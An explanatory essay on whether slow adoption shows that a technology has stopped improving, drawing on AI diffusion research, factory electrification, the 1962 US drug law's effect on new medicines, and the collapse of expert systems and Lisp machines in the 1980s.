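# Does slow adoption mean a technology has stopped improving? Regulatory delay, market trouble and AI progress

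## What slow adoption can and cannot show about technical progress

A technology can improve for years before many people use it, and people can keep using one long after it stops improving. Yet observers often conclude that a technology has stalled when sales disappoint, regulators delay approval, business projects fail or share prices fall. Sometimes they are right, because the product does not work well enough. In other cases the product continues to improve while laws, costs or old habits keep people from using it.

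In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) sorted the replies into three groups. Some economists thought the statistics missed real gains, others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, and David himself thought the gains would come after a long and costly transition. All three explanations fit the weak productivity figures, and none requires that computers had stopped improving. Computers were still improving, and by David's estimate the price of a given amount of computing performance fell by about 20 percent a year.

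David also describes how disappointment leads people to dismiss a technology. Early enthusiasts see its distant future clearly but misjudge the immediate obstacles. When that future doesn't arrive on time, critics of the hype tend to dismiss the technology too. Discussion of language models took a similar turn in 2025, when ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reported weak survey figures alongside claims of a coming AI "bubble", and Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (2025) found that businesses used AI less than the talk suggested.

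### Capability, reliability, adoption and diffusion

Capability is what a technology can do when tested directly, whether or not anyone buys or uses it. Reliability is how consistently it does so in real conditions, including rare ones. A technology can be capable but unreliable. AI agents, for example, are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide their reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do.

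Their measure of consistency shows why an average score is not enough. A tester runs each task several times, takes the success rate *p* for that task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70 percent of attempts. One always completes the same seven tasks in ten and always fails the other three, so *p* is either 1 or 0 and the agent scores a perfect 1. The other has a 70 percent chance at every task and scores 0.16. Although their accuracy is equal, an employer would prefer the first agent, because it can safely be given the seven tasks it always completes, while someone must check everything the second does.

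*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes adoption from diffusion. Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a society, with the changes in work, organisation and law that it requires. A count of adopters can overstate how far diffusion has gone. The essay cites a finding that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

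### Four kinds of friction

Friction is anything that delays or limits use. It comes in four kinds, and they differ in how much they reveal about the technology.

Regulatory friction comes from rules and liability. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for instance, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. Organisational friction comes from habit, distrust and the work of fitting a new tool into existing routines. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a newcomer, human or machine, cannot learn it by reading. Organisational friction can last for decades. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of not modernising.

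Economic friction comes from price and capital. Buyers may not be able to afford the product, or may own older equipment that still works. Sellers may run short of money, since a falling stock market makes it more expensive for firms to raise capital. These shortages are often part of an investment cycle, in which expectations, credit and technical results drive funding and valuations up and down.

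Technical friction arises when a product does not do its job. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. The validation data therefore in effect included the diagnosis, which doctors in a hospital would not yet have made when they needed the prediction.

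Only this last kind bears directly on capability. If a hospital drops the Epic sepsis tool because it misses cases, that is evidence about how well the tool works, whereas a tool held up by the legal department is evidence only about the hospital's legal process. Even a technical failure shows how well a tool worked when it was tried, not how fast the technology is improving. The sepsis tool was poor when the hospitals tried it, but that doesn't establish whether the next version will be better.

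In practice, the different kinds of friction overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the maltreatment of children. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually simple regression. They give safety as a major reason, since it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail in use. We can learn about a technology from a rule only if we know why the rule exists. If a regulator bars a complicated model because its failures are hard to foresee, the friction is regulatory in form, but the cause is doubt about reliability.

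Friction can also slow the technology itself, because some systems improve mainly through use, which produces the data developers need. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with driverless cars. The cars improved through a similar loop of driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. In such fields, slow adoption is a reason to expect slower progress, even when it isn't a sign that progress has already slowed.

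### What counts as a plateau

A plateau is a lasting fall in how fast a specific capability improves, for a specific method or field. A claim that AI has plateaued needs to specify both the capability and the method or field, because people who argue over whether it has are often talking about different quantities.

People who say AI has stopped improving may mean one method or the whole field. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel contrasts two ways of improving language models. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, had improved models along a clean trend as developers added computing power. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had no well-fitted public trend, and Patel cites an estimate that it would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain the size of one GPT generation.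 If either method levelled off, the field might still advance through the other or through something new. Researchers sidelined neural networks for decades before those networks became the basis of nearly all current AI.

Whether progress has slowed also depends on whether it is measured per year or per unit of research effort. The number of papers on AI and machine learning has been doubling in less than two years. If capability rose by the same amount every year while papers grew at that rate, progress per year would be steady but progress per paper would more than halve every two years. Both "no slowdown" and "a severe slowdown" would then be accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the extra papers add little. They cite work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. They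 also note that one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. But this evidence is about the turnover of ideas and is a weak guide to capability, since models improved enormously while the transformer dominated.

Whether AI appears to be improving can also depend on which capability is measured. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. At every major developer, accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability barely moved, which they call an industry-wide plateau in reliability. The sample is small and leaves out the models of late 2026.

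A chart of test scores can also flatten because the test is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that further improvement cannot show. Leading AI benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers therefore prefer measures without a fixed ceiling, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. In December 2025, the evaluation group METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours.

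### From methods to institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor have built the fullest account of why use lags behind capability. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same essay, gives each stage its own measure and its own brakes:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
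| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products and applications | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much the product helps professionals | The last stretch of product work; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
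| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Concluding that a technology has stalled because adoption is slow means using a measurement from the bottom half of this table to judge the top row. Two or three sources of delay lie in between, and any of them could produce the same survey result.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not need to assume a plateau in AI capabilities to predict slow change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and say that their argument holds even if progress in methods could accelerate without limit. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In their newsletter, also named AI as Normal Technology, they rejected support based on that disappointment. Their case had never depended on capabilities reaching a limit, so neither a disappointing model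 nor a breakthrough the next day would affect it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated the point in November 2026, by which time AI was far more capable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also add a technical reservation that the original essay had only hinted at. They write that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but that there is a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If the chasm is real, some of what looks like organisational friction is technical, because much of the work firms want done is open-ended.

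The main challenge to the framework concerns the length of the lag. Sarma and colleagues use a similar division into capability, deployment and social transformation, but warn against assuming that historical gaps will hold for AI. They argue that software reaches users through the cloud almost at once, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that two months is enough time for curious people to sign up but far too short for anyone to reorganise their work. By their account, ChatGPT needed roughly another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. This is a fair reply to the point about user numbers, but it does not address the possibility that AI might do some of the reorganising, which no earlier technology could.

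### The electrification of factories

The standard example of a long lag is the electrification of American factories. In *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) used it to argue that people should look for the economic effects of computers over long periods.

In a factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or waterwheel turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand within the shaft's reach. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) uses trade journals of the time to trace the move to electric motors. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally, they adopted unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

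The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, and were not mainly due to cheaper power. Without the shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new ways of supervising and different skills, which better motors could not have provided.

Factories were slow to adopt electric power. Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1881, but electric motors supplied less than half of one percent of factories' mechanical power at the end of the 1880s. Their share reached about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and it did not pass one half until the 1920s. Output per hour of labour in manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent a year after. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by about half between 1919 and 1929.

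What an observer could reasonably have concluded from the slow adoption of electricity depended on the year. In 1900, a sceptic who blamed the technology for the lag would have been partly right. David notes that the main components of a general electricity supply were in place only around 1902 or 1903, and from 1892 to 1902 the real price of electric power fell by just 1.3 percent a year. By 1919, the same reasoning would have been wrong. The productivity figures still looked poor, but the price of power had fallen by 6.8 percent a year in the decade after 1902–03 and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. Price is an imperfect measure of capability, since larger power stations and cheaper fuel also lower it. But it was a far better guide to the state of electrical engineering than factory productivity was, and anyone could have looked it up.

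The example has limits. Devine mentions another influence on the surge of the 1920s, the rise of large, professionally managed firms that the historian Alfred Chandler described. David used the dynamo to argue that it was too soon, around 1990, to be disappointed in computers, but he warned readers not to treat it as proof that a surge must come. The example is also subject to selection bias, because historians study electrification for its success and write less about technologies that spread slowly because they were bad.

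### How far slow adoption should move an estimate

Probability theory gives a way to put a size on the inference. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if there is a plateau, divided by how probable it is if progress continues. The rule for updating, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely a plateau seemed before the observation, and the posterior odds how likely it should seem afterwards.

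In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a technology has reached a plateau, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. They then learn from a survey that adoption is slow. Slow adoption is very likely if the technology has reached a plateau, with a probability of, say, 0.9. But it is also likely if progress continues, say 0.7, because most new technologies spread slowly. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.29, or about 0.32, which is a probability of about 24 percent.

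Of 100 such technologies, 20 have plateaued, and 18 of those spread slowly. The other 80 are still improving, and 56 of those also spread slowly. So 18 of the 74 technologies that spread slowly have plateaued, and the survey has raised the estimate from 20 to 24 percent. A plateau would produce slow adoption, but people go wrong when they forget to ask how often adoption is slow without one.

With the same numbers, rapid adoption would have been more informative. Its probability is 0.1 under a plateau and 0.3 under continued progress, so observing it would have lowered the estimated probability of a plateau from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Slow adoption is weak evidence because it is common whether or not progress has stopped.

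The conclusion depends on the 0.7, which history and theory can help us judge. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow diffusion is nearly as probable with rapid progress as without it. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a disappointing survey should change almost nobody's mind about capability. The history of electrification supports a high figure for technologies that force their users to reorganise, but it is much weaker evidence about products that people can start using the same day.

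Slow adoption would be evidence of progress only if it were more likely when a technology is improving than when it has plateaued, which is hard to imagine. In the worked case, it slightly raised the probability of a plateau. Defenders of slow-selling technologies often point out that electricity also spread slowly. This comparison can weaken an argument for a plateau, but showing that a technology is improving requires testing it.

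### Where slow adoption is strong evidence

Now suppose the barriers are low. The product is cheap and legal, it fits into what people already do, and they would immediately notice the benefit of a better version. If the technology were still improving, the probability of slow adoption would be perhaps 0.2 instead of 0.7. The likelihood ratio becomes 4.5, and the same 20 percent prior rises to 53 percent, so one survey would be enough to make a plateau more likely than not.

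Patel argues that AI belongs in this category, or soon would if it were as good as its admirers believe. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope" for missing capabilities. He points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost immediately, and that firms hire strangers all the time although it is hard to know who will be any good. An AI worker with human abilities would be easier to take on than either, because it could read a company's files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. If firms are not buying such workers by the million, he argues, it is probably because they do not exist yet. He thought the missing capability was learning on the job.

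Patel's argument is a strong one about the level of capability, and it is hard to answer within Narayanan and Kapoor's framework. But it rests on an analogy rather than on adoption data. The analogy assumes that a firm could give a machine the same access and responsibility as a new employee, which depends partly on law and trust. The argument also doesn't show that progress has plateaued, because a product can improve every month and still fall short of what buyers need. Patel did not claim that it had. He thought models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists had predicted.

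Adoption can show how fast a technology is improving only by comparing successive versions while the barriers to adoption stay the same. If each new release attracts users who rejected the last one, the product is probably improving in ways that matter to them. If new releases stop attracting such users and nothing else has changed, that is good evidence of a plateau in whatever those users care about.

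Barriers to adoption are easy to misjudge, even when they seem low. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people already used. Nearly a year later, according to the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to one on any given day, although for most of that year they could have selected the better model from a menu. Use rose sharply when OpenAI began choosing the model for them.

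## New medicines in the United States after the 1962 drug law

The 1962 drug law raised the barriers to selling new medicines in the United States on a known date. Economists later tried to measure how much of the slowdown that followed came from the new rules and how much from the science.

On 10 October 1962 President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Under the 1938 act a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and it could begin selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on high drug prices and extravagant advertising. His bill got through Congress because of thalidomide, a sedative given for morning sickness that had caused thousands of birth defects in other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had already kept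 the drug off the American market under the old safety rule, according to the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

The 1962 law mainly added a requirement that companies prove a drug worked, using well-controlled clinical studies. Before testing a drug on people, companies had to send the FDA their animal results and a plan for the human trials, which the agency could stop. The FDA also gained control over advertising claims. Companies could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA's review deadline had passed.

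### How far the number of new medicines fell

Economists usually count new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a compound that nobody has marketed before. The count leaves out new combinations, doses and brand names but includes nearly all the major advances. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) reported an average of 41.5 new entities a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

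Critics of the law blamed the cost and delay of approval. The average time the FDA took to approve a new entity rose from 7 months before the law to 27 months by 1967.

The FDA at first replied that the decline was an illusion, because only trivial drugs had disappeared and important ones were arriving as fast as before. Whether this was true depended on which drugs counted as important. Henry Grabowski, in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), printed four FDA assessments that disagree widely. The 1971 assessment lists 76 important new drugs for 1957–61 and 41 for 1966–70. The 1974 assessment lists 22 and 20, which fits the agency's claim of a steady rate. Sales figures supported the view that the decline was real. New chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20 percent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 accounted for only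 5.5 percent.

The FDA's other explanation was that the easy discoveries had run out. Many antibiotics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure had been discovered in the 1940s and 1950s, and the diseases that remained were those that scientists understood least. In 1974 the FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said, "In many areas of biomedical knowledge, we are on a plateau." As evidence, he pointed out that the number of new drugs had also fallen in England, France and West Germany, where the American law did not apply. He expected the plateau to end when basic science produced new ideas.

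On the American figures alone, it was hard to choose between these explanations, since both predicted fewer new drugs at a higher cost each.

### Peltzman's forecast of a world without the law

Peltzman tried to work out how many new drugs would have appeared if Congress had done nothing. He assumed that companies want a larger range of drugs when they expect a larger market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the range they want and the range that exists. This gives an equation for the number of new entities in a year, *n*:

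*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

*X* measures the number of prescriptions sold about two years earlier, and *P* measures spending on doctors at that time. *N* is the number of entities introduced so far, and *k* is the share of the gap that companies close in a year. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that companies closed about two thirds of the gap each year. Using prescriptions and medical spending from the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new entities a year, some 25 more than appeared. Peltzman attributed "all of the observed difference" to the amendments.

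One objection to attributing the decline to the law is that it began earlier. New chemical entities peaked at 63 in 1959 and fell to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman answered that his equation reproduces nearly all of that fall. In his model, a lull follows a burst of new drugs because companies have already filled most of the gap in the market.

This answer is weaker than it looks. Peltzman estimated four numbers from only fifteen annual observations, so a close fit to the earlier ups and downs is not very surprising. The same lull would appear if the burst of the late 1950s had used up the easy discoveries instead of filling the market, and his equation cannot separate the two explanations. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, made the broader criticism that Peltzman left out all supply-side factors. He attributed to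 the law whatever his demand variables could not explain after 1962, including any effect of depleted research opportunities, greater caution after thalidomide, or better and more expensive safety tests.

Nobody had a reliable measure of remaining scientific opportunity. In 1972 another economist, Martin Baily, had tried to include depletion directly, using the average number of drugs introduced in earlier years as a stand-in for how much of the science companies had used up. With data from 1954 to 1969, both depletion and regulation seemed to matter. When Grabowski and his co-authors added five more years of data, the estimated effect of depletion shrank to less than a tenth of its former size and was no longer statistically significant.

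### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas avoided the need for such a measure by comparing the United States with Britain, which shared America's science but not its new law. Britain had a strong research-based drug industry and similar standards of medical training. In 1963 it began reviewing drugs for safety before sale, much as the United States already did, but it did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971.

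They compared research productivity, measured as the number of new entities discovered and introduced in a country per million dollars of research spending. They adjusted the spending for inflation and allowed five years between spending and sale. A simple count of drugs would also have reflected changes in research budgets, which were growing quickly.

| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
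|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell by a factor of about 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. The American efficacy rule did not apply to drugs sold in Britain, so something else must have caused most of the British fall. One possible cause is depletion, since researchers in both countries shared scientific knowledge and could not repeat discoveries already made. Caution after thalidomide and more elaborate safety science would also have affected both countries.

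If these shared causes had the same proportional effect in the United States, American productivity would have fallen by a factor of 2.8 without the law, from 0.232 to about 0.082. It actually fell to 0.039. On this assumption, regulation accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1. Economists now call this approach difference-in-differences. It compares changes in two places, so fixed differences between them, such as Britain's higher initial productivity, do not affect the result.

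A more detailed calculation used annual American data from 1954 to 1974 and allowed for a steady decline as well as a sudden drop when the law arrived:

log(productivity) = −0.49 − 0.85 × (law in force) − 0.10 × (years up to 1960) − 0.15 × (years after 1960)

The 0.10 is the decline of about 10 percent a year before the law. Grabowski and colleagues took the 0.15 from Britain, where productivity fell by about 15 percent a year in the 1960s. The 0.85 is the sudden drop, so by this estimate the law multiplied the average research cost of a new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions, which used the FDA's approval times to measure strictness or allowed for longer development, gave factors as low as 1.8. The economists estimated that the law accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost per drug.

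The timing of the American decline supports attributing part of it to the law and part to an older trend. When the economists let the American data determine the trend after 1960, they estimated that productivity fell by about 9 percent a year, almost the same rate as before. In addition to this steady decline, productivity dropped sharply around the time of the law. British productivity declined more smoothly, with no statistically significant drop in 1962 or 1963.

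### Whether Britain was a fair comparison

The comparison works only if Britain shows what would have happened in America without the law. But American rules could also affect Britain, because drug companies sell worldwide. According to Grabowski, American firms made between 38 and 47 percent of prescription drug sales in Britain from 1962 to 1974. If the new law led them to develop fewer drugs, fewer would reach British patients too. Much of the fall in new drugs in Britain was a fall in drugs discovered in America, so Schmidt's figures from other countries did not rule out the American law as a cause.

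For this reason the 1978 study counted only drugs discovered in British laboratories. This removes most of the problem, but British firms also hoped to sell in America and had to plan for its more expensive tests. Some of the British fall may therefore have come from the American law, and some from Britain's own safety reviews after 1963. No drop is visible in 1963, but this is only modest reassurance, because the test had only eleven years of data and could easily have missed a small effect.

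Both problems make the estimate for the American law too low. Suppose regulation of either kind had reduced British productivity by a factor of 1.3. The shared causes would then explain a fall by a factor of 2.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.2, and the American law would explain 5.9 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.7 instead of 2.1. The economists chose their assumptions so that such errors would understate the effect of regulation.

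They could not do this for every source of error. In a report on the competitive position of American drug firms, the US National Academies noted that the American share of sales and innovation had been shrinking in many industries as other countries grew faster after the Second World War. If something general was holding back American industry, the comparison would overstate the drug law's effect. This objection has limited force, because a shrinking share of the world's innovation is not the same as fewer discoveries per research dollar. A more practical weakness is that the British figures from before the law cover only two years, so an unusually good or bad pair of years would change the result.

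Britain then tightened its own rules, which provided a partial test of the method. Its Medicines Act took full effect in 1971 and required proof that drugs worked. From 1966–70 to 1970–74, productivity fell by 58 percent in Britain and 26 percent in the United States, the reverse of the earlier pattern. One would expect this if such rules reduced productivity, although American companies were by then doing more of their research abroad, which made the two countries harder to separate.

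Even research productivity does not directly measure what scientists could do. The figures also reflected delayed or refused approval, because an American discovery that went on sale only in London did not count towards the American total. More direct evidence came from William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist who compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States. He found that British doctors widely prescribed some drugs that Americans could not buy, and considered some of them the best choice for certain conditions. A depletion of research opportunities cannot explain why a drug already in use in Britain was missing from American pharmacies. Wardell's comparison was possible within a decade of the law and required no model of drug discovery. It could show that regulation contributed to the American shortage, but not why researchers everywhere were finding fewer new drugs.

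Regulation probably slowed that search as well. One study estimated the pre-tax return on American drug research at 22.8 percent in the early 1960s and 6.6 percent for drugs introduced from 1966 to 1972. If those figures are right, companies had less reason to pay for the research that would lead to later drugs.

### What later research says about depletion

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a fall of roughly a hundredfold. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. A hundredfold fall is between six and seven halvings, and a law that doubled the cost of a new drug would account for one of them, so it is hard to treat the 1962 law as the main cause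 of the long decline. Regulation as a whole could account for more of it, because regulators continued to add requirements after 1962.

The size of the decline is uncertain. Cockburn, an economist at Boston University, argued that the later part was exaggerated because the price of research had risen faster than the inflation adjustments allowed. Scannell also points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that FDA approval does not mean the same thing today as it did in the 1960s.

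Depletion is a weaker explanation for the long decline than it might seem. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley object that people who say the low-hanging fruit is gone rarely specify what the fruit is. They often infer from the rising cost of research that the remaining opportunities are harder to reach, then use that difficulty to explain the rising cost. The argument is circular unless someone can measure opportunity separately, a problem Baily also faced.

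Scannell's version avoids the circular reasoning. When patents expire, good drugs become cheap but work as well as before, so a new drug for the same disease has to be better than a cheap and excellent old one. Companies move to other diseases, such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory tests and animal experiments poorly predict what will help patients. Researchers may still have plenty of ideas and compounds to try, but they can no longer use their best tests profitably, because those tests worked for diseases that now have cheap treatments.

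Scannell's other main explanation is that researchers gave up productive methods. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new drugs on patients with a freedom that would horrify people today. The 1962 amendments helped end this by requiring informed consent from people in drug studies. Part of what looks like scientific exhaustion may therefore be a result of protecting patients, and the 1978 study's separation of regulation from other causes is less clear than it appears from its figures.

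The decline stopped around 2010. *The endless frontier?* (2020) describes a steady rise in approvals and better targeting of cancer drugs, and Scannell says the yearly number of approvals has roughly doubled. He credits genetic methods, which help researchers match a disease mechanism to the patients who have it. In 1974 Schmidt said that dramatic progress would have to wait for something like this. The recovery is still modest compared with the earlier fall, and many of the new drugs are for rare diseases, so fewer patients can use each one.

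## Expert systems and computer chess during the AI slump of the late 1980s

The market for artificial intelligence collapsed in the late 1980s, but not because of a new law. By 1985 businesses were investing about a billion dollars a year in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). In 1986 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little forecast a $12 billion AI market in 1990, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a history of the AI companies. Actual revenue was around $400 million.

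By May 1988 the director of Arthur D. Little's AI programme had told an engineering newspaper that AI was "clearly not the broadly based technology people thought it was". Horton (1988) reposted the article online, in *Symbolics stock*, for investors and programmers wondering what had gone wrong. The director was right about expert systems, which had a serious technical limit, but other kinds of AI improved throughout the slump.

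### How XCON worked

An expert system consists of a set of rules and a general program called an inference engine. Programmers interview specialists and write down the specialists' knowledge as rules. The inference engine then works out which rules apply to a given case.

The best-known example configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A typical order for one of its VAX machines had about 90 components, and customers often chose parts that would not work together or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which held up production. DEC had repeatedly tried and failed to automate this work, as DEC engineer Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond*. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built a rule-based program for the job, which DEC called XCON.

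McDermott (1980), in *R1*, prints two of its rules in English. In simplified form, they are:

- IF the current task is connecting devices, and a disk drive with two ports is still unconnected, and two controllers of the right type have nothing attached, THEN connect the drive to both controllers.
- IF the current task is filling slots in the cabinet, and the next part is a terminal interface with no panel space yet, and enough suitable slots are free, THEN start checking panel space.

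XCON kept a description of the half-finished computer in memory. It found the rules whose conditions matched the description, carried one out, updated the description and repeated the process. The second rule above changes the current task, which allows a different group of rules to apply. The conditions were so specific that the program rarely had to undo a step.

In late 1979 six experts checked 50 orders that XCON had configured, spending an hour or two on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, the program configured all 50 orders correctly, although rerunning the same orders was a weak test. Its later record is better evidence. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. DEC later claimed savings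 of more than $40 million for XCON and a related system together.

### Why adding rules stopped helping

Expert systems were unreliable outside the situations their rules covered. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, chose antibiotics about as accurately as physicians did. But in 1984 John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp, pointed out that it would prescribe a cholera patient two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would already have died of dehydration. MYCIN had no rule about this danger and no general knowledge of the body from which to infer it.

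Researchers knew about this weakness at the height of the boom. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explained that most practical systems relied on ready-made tactics from experts instead of first principles. Programs that reasoned from first principles took such small steps that they were too slow for real problems. Developers therefore had to choose between these slow programs and fast ones that failed on unfamiliar cases.

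The other problem was upkeep. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. XCON began with about 750 rules and had 2,500 by 1984. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

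DEC kept selling new components, so the rules could never be finished. The rules also depended on each other. Even in the 1980 version, an average of three different rules could follow any given rule, so a programmer who changed one had to consider what it might set off. An outsider who measured progress by counting rules would have seen rapid growth, but not that each change was taking more work.

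DEC could afford this. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be about $6 million, far less than the savings DEC claimed. DEC spread that cost over many thousands of similar orders, but most companies had no task on that scale, and AI specialists were scarce and expensive.

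Some researchers thought AI systems needed much more knowledge. In the mid-1980s Doug Lenat began the Cyc project to write down everyday common sense, which he estimated would take 2,000 person-years. He expected the system to then learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules without fulfilling this plan.

Faster computers did not solve the problem either. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, expecting existing expert systems to be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Hardware improved enormously, but XCON had already needed only about two and a half minutes of computing time per order in 1979. The slow part was getting knowledge from experts and keeping it up to date, which faster chips could not do.

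Some projects failed for reasons other than the limits of the method. Many expert systems were written in Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, and did not connect to company databases. Phillips found that firms using standard languages did better. Some systems also solved the wrong problem. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saves little time.

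These obstacles would have existed even if the rules had worked perfectly. But companies adopted relational databases in the same period, although these also came out of research laboratories, were hard to build and required new skills, so corporate resistance to new software cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence from XCON is stronger because upkeep became harder even after DEC had trained its staff and fitted the program into its factories.

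### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

The most visible failure of the slump was in hardware. Lisp programs constantly create and discard lists of data, which takes a lot of memory, and the shared computers of the 1970s ran them badly. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) therefore designed a computer for Lisp. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report in *Symbolics, Inc* that one short function, for example, took up 160 bits on the MIT machine and 576 bits on a PDP-10, the standard laboratory computer.

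Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., grew out of the MIT laboratory to sell the design. By 1986 the market was worth about $200 million a year, and Symbolics had 58 percent of it. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in April 1987. Symbolics's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988, a drop of 45 percent in two years. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

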